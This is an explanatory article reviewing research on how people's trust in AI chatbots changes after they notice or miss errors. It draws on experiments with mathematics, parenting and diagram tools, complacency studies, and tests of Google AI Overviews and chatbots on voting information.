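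People could think too little of a chatbot that fails at spelling and too much of one that gets museum dates wrong, either because they miss the harder errors or because they draw the wrong conclusion from errors they know about. Pointing out the hard errors would help with the first problem but wouldn't be enough to fix the second.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux told people whether each answer was right, so the comparison did not depend on people noticing errors. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school test and measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) answered 82% correctly. Its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult the questions were for humans, and it failed about a fifth of them across the whole range of difficulty.

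On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of success on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its accuracy on easy sums and underestimated it on hard ones.

To see how people learn from an error, the researchers used three steps:

1. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question.
2. They saw its answer to another question, either easy or hard, and learned whether that answer was right.
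3. They estimated its chance on the first question again.

Among the 425 people who saw a failure, estimates fell further when the failed question was easy. On average, 9% of adults had got the easy questions wrong and 77% the hard ones. With that difference in difficulty, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, according to the researchers' statistical model. When people were judging another person instead of ChatGPT, the gap was about 11 points, though that figure comes from only 114 people. People therefore seem to count easy failures more heavily than hard ones for AI, as they do for humans, but the difference is smaller.

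Difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also generalize directly between similar tasks. Participants always had to predict how ChatGPT would do on a hard question, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant, which would have partly hidden the effect of projection.

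In a further experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a question to an AI or to a random person, and saw each time whether their choice got it right. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of both correctly. Participants then decided who should handle ten questions of each type. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI was the best plan, with an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

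When the AI had a name, "Morgan", and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants gave it all the questions. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. Projection can thus create too much trust as well as too little, since people who see an AI beat humans at hard questions may assume it also beats them at easy ones. However, these figures come from 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box version also reduced the share who gave the AI all the questions but did not increase the share who chose the best plan. The researchers think those participants had misjudged which questions were hard for people, so they labeled the hard and easy questions more clearly the second time.

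Most users know little about how a model works, so human performance is a natural first guess, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a mistake. Someone who assumed nothing about difficulty would avoid the errors projection causes but would need many more examples to learn what the system can do. Dreyfuss and Raux present ChatGPT 3.5 as an illustration, and a newer model's failures may follow human difficulty more closely.

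### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Most chatbot users never see a list of mathematics results, so Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that people have vetted, and when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these failures look sillier than others. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of answers like these, given to two users who had asked the same thing in different words. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to make that mistake. In each of the final five pairs, the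 two answers were equally useless but differed clearly in how reasonable the mistake was.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three good answers, followed by two useless ones. Half of them saw the more reasonable of each pair of useless answers, and the other half saw the less reasonable one. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the less reasonable answers. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

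In the following three weeks, 1.3% of the people who had seen unreasonable answers used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

How reasonable an error seems is different from how hard the question is, but it may matter more for obscure facts. If a chatbot says Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 and someone finds that it was 1986, they may well forgive such a reasonable mistake, as they would from a tour guide. An answer of 1786 would damage their trust more. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) similarly speculates that a mistake reduces a robot's perceived reliability less when the robot's action resembles the intended task.

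This kind of forgiveness can be misplaced. For someone who needs the exact date, 1987 is as wrong as 1786 and far more likely to go unnoticed.

### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but mostly did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

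Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid that price rather than their bid. Participants do best under this rule by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth, because if they bid more they might overpay, and if they bid less they might miss a price they would have accepted. Someone who cares only about average winnings and bids $0.25 must therefore think the tool has about a 50% chance of success.

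More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. These bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Participants may have doubted that they could write instructions as good as the ones they had seen.

The type of error made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, and the gap was not statistically significant. Here is how the three experiments on known failures compare:

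| | Mathematics | Parenting chatbot | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw failures | 425 | 905 | 577 |
| Failures each person saw | 1 | 2 out of 5 answers | 1, 3 or 5 out of 10 attempts |
| Measure | Estimated chance of solving a hard question | Choice between a chatbot and articles | Bid to use the tool |
| After easy or unreasonable failures | Estimate fell about 5 points more | 39% chose the chatbot, against 49% | $0.23, against $0.25 (not significant) |

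The mathematics and diagram results may not conflict, because a true effect of three or four percentage points would fit both. The gap in the mathematics estimates was about 5 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of about 2. The gap in bids, roughly 1 cent before rounding, amounts to about 2 percentage points of expected success, also with a standard error of about 2.

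Anthis and colleagues chose the sample size for the diagram experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents in bids, but even two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Errors on easy tasks could therefore lower bids by nearly as much as two extra errors without the experiment clearly detecting it.

The mathematics questions also varied much more in difficulty than the diagrams did. The simplest diagrams had three boxes and the most complex had seven, sometimes with a fork. Most people could draw any of them, so even a failure on a "hard" diagram may have looked like a failure at something easy. Participants in the diagram experiment also saw ten results and a summary, so they had less need to guess the tool's general ability from a single failure.

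Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation based on two properties of an error pattern. *Alignment* is how well the pattern fits what people expected, and *clarity* is how sure they are of what the tool can and can't do. Neither requires a tool to resemble a person. A calculator excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but it behaves as people expect, and they readily rely on it. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams were less aligned with expectations than the other pattern, but both were easy to see. If clarity is what people need, they would not have minded a tool that failed at simple diagrams, because they knew when it would fail.

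The researchers propose to test this by linking errors to something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a label, or by scattering them at random. Confident errors about obscure facts are more like the errors in this proposed test than those in the original. A user who finds one wrong museum date can't tell from it which other dates are wrong, so on this account trust could fall further than it did with the diagrams.

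Two further results suggest that difficulty had some effect even here. Relative to their earlier ratings, people rated AI in general as less helpful to them after seeing errors on easy diagrams than after seeing errors on hard ones. This difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. A possible explanation is that people who follow AI news have already heard that these systems can fail at simple things.

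### Do errors on low-stakes topics cost less trust?

None of these experiments varied the stakes. A chatbot can fail at an easy question that matters a great deal, such as which of two dates comes first in a legal deadline, or at a hard one that matters to nobody. Warren and colleagues came closer to a comparison of stakes in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI. Each saw a screenshot of one question to a chatbot, with either a right or a wrong answer:

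| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How should I care for a snake plant? | Let the soil dry out between waterings and keep the plant out of direct sun | Water it every day and put it in direct sun |
| How fast does a 2 kg block accelerate under a force of 4 N, without friction? | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| What is the dose of labetalol for high blood pressure? | Start at 100 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day |

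Participants first judged the answer without knowing whether it was right. They gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random right answer would get a higher rating than a random wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. People missed most of the errors, even though the chatbot's physics answer visibly multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

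Participants trusted the medical answers least. But among those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic, so their extra suspicion applied to both the correct dose of labetalol and the dangerous one. A suspicious person who looks up the dose is safer, but one who ignores the answer may miss good advice.

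Participants' responses to confidence indicators show that they had little basis for judging the answers. Some saw a label or speech bubble marked high or low confidence, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and some saw source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators carried no information about which answers were right. Even so, participants gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. That difference was about as large as the difference between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

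Other participants saw only source icons or no indicator. Initial trust was highest with source icons and plain confidence labels and lowest with percentages, but the differences were small and disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right.

Learning whether the answer was right had a far larger effect than anything else in the experiment. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on the five-point scale when they learned that the answer was wrong, and rose by 0.45 points when it was right. Warren and colleagues compare the fall to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm quickly after seeing it make mistakes.

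The imbalance may be rational. Someone who already expects a right answer learns much more from a wrong one than from a right one. If trust worked like a probability, people who thought the answer had roughly a 76% chance of being right could reasonably lower their trust after a wrong answer about three times as much as they would raise it after a right one.

Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen an indication of high confidence, slightly more than the 0.41 points among those who had seen an indication of low confidence. In the researchers' separate interviews, one person said that after a wrong answer marked as highly confident they would "probably not use AI again".

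The topic did not significantly change how much trust people lost on learning that an answer was wrong, even though following wrong advice about labetalol could put someone in hospital and following wrong plant advice would only kill a houseplant. This fits the cost-benefit rule for checking, in which an error is evidence about *p*, the chance that the next answer is wrong, and the harm it could do is part of *L*, the loss. A careful person could therefore lose the same amount of trust after either error and still check drug doses more often, because *L* is larger for a wrong dose.

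There are other possible explanations. Trust in medical answers started lower, so it had less room to fall on a scale whose lowest score is 1. Participants were also reading a stranger's conversation, so none of them stood to lose anything by following the advice. They may have marked the chatbot down for being wrong without considering the consequences.

The comparison is also a weak test of stakes because it used one question per topic, and the questions differ in much more than the harm an error could do. Many people have kept a houseplant, few know the dose of labetalol, and anyone who remembers Newton's second law can check the physics answer. A better test would keep the error the same and change what the answer is used for. For example, the same physics calculation could be part of a quiz for some participants and part of a brake design for others.

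Warren and colleagues did not measure checking either. They asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, and people who trust it less won't necessarily check its next answer. They asked immediately after revealing the truth, so the ratings can't show how long the loss of trust lasts or whether distrust that began with a question about a houseplant would extend to an answer about a drug dose.

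## Does experience with trivial answers change how people treat consequential ones?

Experience with an AI on one kind of question partly changes what people expect from it on another kind. The evidence comes mostly from short experiments in which participants learned at once whether each answer was right. People who ask a chatbot about museums rarely get such immediate feedback. No published experiment seems to have followed people from trivial questions to a consequential one.

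### How unnoticed errors could mislead a careful user

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot 200 trivial questions over a few months, and 18 of the answers (9%) are wrong. She checks ten answers at random and finds about one error (0.9 on average). If she assumes the other 190 answers were right, her estimate of the error rate will average 0.9/200, or 0.45%.

Then she asks a question where a wrong answer would cost her $100 and a check takes $2 worth of her time. At the true error rate her expected loss is $9, so she should check. She applies the cost-benefit rule correctly, but her estimated error rate is too low and puts the expected loss at $0.45, so she doesn't check.

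Her decision depends on the share of errors she notices:

| Errors noticed, out of 18 | Estimated error rate | Expected loss on the $100 question | Does she make the $2 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45% | $0.45 | No |
| 4 | 2% | $2 | Break-even |
| 9 | 4.5% | $4.50 | Yes |
| 18 | 9% | $9 | Yes |

The break-even loss is about $22 at the true error rate and about $444 at her estimated rate, so her misplaced trust causes harm only when the possible loss is between those amounts.

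The result depends mainly on the assumption that she counts unchecked answers as right. If she used only the ten answers she had checked, her estimate would average 9%. But ten checks are too few to rely on, since about 38% of people in her position would find no errors.

The example also assumes that she started with no opinion. If she had expected 10% of answers to be wrong, as firmly as if she had already seen 100 answers, her estimate would be (10 + 0.9)/300, or 3.6%, and she would check. She would also check if she spotted enough errors without looking anything up, such as miscounted letters. And if the chatbot were wrong on only 1% of consequential questions, she would be right to skip the check.

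Suppose instead that she treats consequential questions as a separate kind and expects 10% of medical answers to be wrong, whatever happened with the museums. Her expected loss is then $10, so she checks. If she mixes the two expectations, she stops checking only when the trivial experience gets more than 84% of the weight. If she expected only 3% of medical answers to be wrong, a weight of 39% would be enough. The argument therefore depends on how much of an expectation people carry from one subject to another, and researchers have measured something close to that.

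### Does lost trust spread to other kinds of question?

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied errors that people do notice. Participants in their betting game saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the answer was right. The researchers invented the questions because, when they tried real trivia, participants looked up the answers to win more money.

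For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right, ranging from 45 to 85% for right answers and from 20 to 55% for wrong ones. Another group saw the same pattern except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was wrong every time with 70 to 100% confidence.

Bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the five confident errors. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents.

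Trust recovered very slowly, if at all. In a version that varied the number of errors, people who had seen five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents on questions up to the 40th and 5.3 cents on later ones, while people who had seen none bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. By then both groups were about equally good at judging the answers (90% and 92% correct), so the extra caution no longer helped and cost people money. From the 19th question on, the group that had seen five errors won an average of 158 cents, compared with 207 cents for the group that had seen none.

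A single confident error lowered bets by about half a cent, which was not statistically significant. The woman with 200 trivial answers notices only about one error, so this evidence suggests she would learn little from it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads by mixing trivia with mathematics, labeling each question with its type, and putting the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Average bets were 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other. People evidently distinguished between the two types but also trusted the AI less overall.

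The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, and the stakes were the same for both types. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses, as with a search engine, might weaken these reactions.

The closest later experiment, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), also used scripted answers instead of a live chatbot. Its 240 participants worked with one AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the right answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

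Participants partly carried over their estimates of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's started the next task with an estimate 3.0 or 4.3 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Some of this may reflect that certain people are optimistic about any AI. But when the researchers left participants' own beliefs out of the model, the assistant's true accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. Optimism can't explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

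Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because the same program does all three tasks and a weakness in one is at least some evidence about the others. Within each task, participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so they learned slowly from both successes and failures.

A carryover of 30 to 43% is well below the 84% needed to stop the woman from checking if she expected 10% of medical answers to be wrong, but close to the 39% needed if she expected 3%. The 30 to 43% range comes from a different setting and is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experience with trivial answers would mostly affect people who already think errors on serious subjects are rare.

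### Which answers change people's minds about which questions?

People may generalize from an AI's answers more between some subjects than others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then estimated the chance again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change.

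The researchers then concentrated on pairs likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when a change would occur. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change how well people expected the model that gave it to do basic arithmetic.

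These results support the view that people judge a chatbot separately on each subject. But each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Seeing 200 correct answers about sitcoms could still give people a general impression that the chatbot is knowledgeable, even if seeing one may not.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model could do worse when people decide what to use it for. One of their examples, with numbers added here, runs as follows:

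1. Model A can do arithmetic but no calculus. A user sees this and gives it only her 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly.
2. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. The user sees it solve a hard problem and assumes that it can do all mathematics.
3. She gives model B 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.
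4. If a right answer gains her $1 and a wrong one loses her $0.50, model B is the better choice, at $150 against $100.
5. If a wrong answer loses her $10, model B costs her $800, while model A still earns her $100.

Real models have failed in similar ways. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

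To test the idea more broadly, the researchers compared eight models' answers with BERT's predictions of what people would expect. Their score gave more weight to misplaced confidence when errors were more harmful. For a user who needs at least a 50% chance of a right answer, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). For a user who needs at least a 99% chance, because a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca had the best (0.392).

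This reversal is only weak evidence that better models are more dangerous. When errors count this heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. Judging by the two scores, people would give either model a little over a 60% chance on the questions it failed, so someone who needs 99% confidence would not act on its answers. The beliefs were also predictions, and all eight models are several generations old. The argument still applies to any model, old or new, whose successes suggest abilities it lacks.

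### Complacency with reliable machines

Pilots and control-room operators faced a similar problem long before chatbots. People who monitor an automated system sometimes check it less often than they should and miss failures as a result, which researchers call *complacency*. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring it, complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

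Extreme reliability seems to make failure hard to imagine. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once every 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes much of the problem to attention, with complacency appearing when people's other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent *automation bias*, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag.

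The cost-benefit rule recommends checking a reliable system less often, so doing so is complacent only when people cut back further than the error rate justifies. As models improve, users may find it harder to tell whether they are checking too little. If only 1% of the 200 trivial answers were wrong, about 90% of users who checked ten at random would find no error. Those users would have no direct evidence that the chatbot ever makes mistakes, but a $2 check would still be well worth making on a question with $1,000 at stake.

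The comparison with autopilots has limits. A pilot who misses a failure will often find out soon, whereas someone who accepts a wrong museum date may never find out. Monitoring an autopilot also takes continuous attention, while checking a chatbot's answer takes a separate decision to look something up. Divided attention could explain why a person accepts an answer while cooking dinner, but it explains less about someone who considers checking and decides against it.

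### What happens over weeks of use?

If complacency affects chatbot users, they should check answers less often as the weeks go by. Nobody seems to have measured this in the same people during ordinary use, but several recent studies recorded related changes.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) analyzed people's conversations with an AI over a month. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% on the study's measure, and independent thinking stayed low, at about 7%. But participants also questioned the AI more, with the rate rising from 12.8% to 17.7% by the second week before slipping to 15.6% in the fourth. Because both agreement and questioning increased over the month, the results don't clearly show that vigilance faded, though questioning a chatbot is not the same as checking its answers.

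People seem to think better of chatbots as they use them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over several sessions, participants in every group saw the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, and reported growing closeness to it. The illustration would predict such a rise if people rarely noticed errors, but the rise could also happen because the chatbot was helpful or because users learned to ask better questions.

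The largest body of field data concerns programmers. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including many with its coding tool Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the tool act without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just be changing the default setting that requires them to approve every action.

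These programmers may now step in when something looks wrong instead of giving routine approval. This can work for code because code often fails visibly when someone runs it. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool, which would make the remaining experienced users look more trusting.

In the browser-tracking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33), and people who trusted them more were less likely to open other websites. This could be because using chatbots makes people complacent, or because trusting people choose to use them more. People did not become less likely to open other websites over the six questions. Whether the first answer they saw was right also made no significant difference, but nobody told them which answers were right.

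### Do people keep separate expectations for serious subjects?

A critic of the whole argument could say that people can tell the difference between a museum date and a drug dose, and that they judge the chatbot separately on each subject. The harmless errors they notice would then teach them to be cautious.

People start with different levels of trust for different tasks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) asked participants how comfortable they were relying on a language model instead of web search for five health-related tasks. They were least comfortable using the model to answer medical questions, and consistently preferred it only for emotional companionship.

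Experience can carry over even when people trust some kinds of answers less than others to begin with. Someone who trusts medical answers less than museum answers may come to trust both a little more after months of apparently correct trivia. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants had different expectations for grammar and for pictures but still carried over part of their experience.

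There is good evidence that harmless errors teach people caution when they notice the errors. In the betting game, confident errors made people more careful even with the type of question that had none, and in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, more errors led people to bid less. But people can also become too cautious. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people who met a system's weaknesses early on later underestimated it. It also describes a tendency to decide that a model either can or can't do something, which would lead people to refuse to use it at all after a few bad answers.

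Both experiments on carryover revealed the right answer every time, so they are better evidence on the critic's claim that trivial errors teach caution than on whether misplaced trust grows slowly when errors go unnoticed and so teach no caution. The case for misplaced trust is less direct, and combines the finding that people carry over part of their expectations with the assumption that they probably miss most errors on obscure facts. Each part is plausible, but the size of the combined effect is unknown. The measured carryover suggests that it would be modest for anyone already wary of medical answers.

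A direct test would have two groups ask a chatbot trivial questions for several weeks. One group would learn about every error, and the other would get the same answers with no corrections. A third group would ask no trivial questions. Everyone would then ask the same chatbot a question with $100 at stake, while software recorded whether they looked the answer up. If unnoticed errors lead to misplaced trust, the uncorrected group should check least often and the corrected group most often. If people keep separate expectations for questions that matter, all three groups should check equally often.

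## What does a score on trivia say about questions that matter?

A trivia score predicts how well a system will answer similar trivia, but it has been a poor guide to answers about voting and health. Error rates on those subjects varied widely with the questions and the grading, and many answers failed by leaving something out. A person who judges a chatbot's medical answers by its record on museums and a newspaper that judges the chatbot by a trivia test both assume that accuracy on trivia carries over to other subjects.

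### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

The startup Oumi put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, at the request of the New York Times. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the model behind its AI overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times reported that the share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%. But correct answers became harder to confirm, because the share of them that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

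One of the errors was the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum. Another came when Google was asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but its overview linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member. A third question asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the overview named the Neuse River, although the tourism website it had found gave the right answer, the Little River. Anyone who clicked through and read carefully could have caught the last two errors.

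Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview and saved the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the answer with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the passages supported each claim. One unsupported claim was enough to fail an overview whose main answer was right. Oumi reports that only 39% of the February overviews it could assess were both correct and fully supported, although the sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

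Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

Wrong reference answers can explain only part of the result. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so even if Google's overviews were right on all of those questions and were marked wrong each time, correcting the answers would lower the February error rate only from 9% to about 6%. Wrong reference answers also can't explain the improvement since October, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version that Google prefers, differ by only about three percentage points.

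The use of AI graders casts more doubt on the figures for support than on those for correct answers. A program can easily check whether two years match, but people may disagree about whether a page supports a sentence. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared an openly available version of Oumi's checker with human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67% of them supported, and the checker 54%. A manual check of Oumi's newer version found few mistakes, but it covered only 25 overviews.

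Google's complaint about unrealistic questions is harder to dismiss, and Oumi did not really answer it. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI kept a question only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered it incorrectly. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told her that the complaint was "somewhat valid", though he considers outside tests essential. SimpleQA Verified doesn't solve the problem, because Google drew it from the same questions.

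### Does Google give millions of wrong answers an hour?

According to the New York Times story, Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those wrong. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches through Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Only about 8% of the searches were phrased as questions, while every SimpleQA item is. About half the searches concerned sports and 15% entertainment.

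The error rate across all overviews depends on the mix of questions:

overall error rate = sum over all kinds of question of (share of overviews × error rate for that kind)

SimpleQA gives the error rate for one kind, and nobody outside Google knows how common that kind is. As an illustration, if 5% of overviews answered questions as hard as SimpleQA's, with 9% wrong, and the other 95% answered easier ones, with 1% wrong, the overall error rate would be 1.4%. The hourly total changes a great deal with these assumptions:

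| Searches that show an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1.4% | 1.1 million |

A figure in the low millions is therefore plausible, but it is a guess. Trending searches over-represent news and sudden surges of interest, so 13.7% may be wrong for searches in general. The count could also be too low, because Oumi marked only the answer to the question asked. The overviews Xu and colleagues examined contained about 13 claims each, and the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, or roughly one claim for every three overviews. One overview said the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while its source described the spacecraft looping around the Moon without entering orbit.

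Even an exact count would not measure harm, since the wrong river near Goldsboro adds as much to it as a wrong drug dose.

### How often do people ask consequential questions?

Health made up only 0.5% of the trending searches, but if the same share applied to all of Google's searches, people would make 25 billion health searches a year. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 26.6% of their health searches. At that rate, Google would show about 760,000 health overviews an hour. The true number is probably higher, because people search for things like headaches every day, and steady interest doesn't make a subject trend.

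Election questions are also rare in chatbot logs. Anthropic found requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, made for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, of 650,000 questions about politics a week across chatbots. Yet *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans said in a survey that they had used AI to look up election information. Someone who asks a chatbot about voting once a year adds almost nothing to its logs but could still lose their vote because of a wrong answer.

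A test that sampled real conversations at random would therefore contain very few questions of this kind. SimpleQA's questions are harder than those people usually ask, but even a perfectly representative test would show little about how accurately a model answers questions about polling places.

### Tests on voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on questions that voters ask. The best-known results appeared in McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the Dewey Square Group to test seven chatbots and search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*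 (2026).

The researchers also graded errors by their consequences. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. So even on a consequential subject, fewer than half of the faulty answers seemed likely to do harm.

The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

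Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's responses through the API and the website and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, since voters use the website, but the two would have to differ greatly to bring an error rate of one in three down to one in ten.

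A separate test gave a similar ranking. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June on 15 practical questions for each of ten states. The models were the ones consumers get for free, with web search on. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, did so for 61 to 66%. The researchers used APIs for both GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so API use alone can't explain the gap between their scores.

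Of the English answers, 29% were incomplete (16%), outdated (6%) or wrong (6%). Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, a figure that excludes incomplete answers. But their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls. By that definition, the share that could lead to a lost vote is closer to 29%.

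The models also did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete compared with 71% in English. A test written only in English, like SimpleQA, can't measure that gap.

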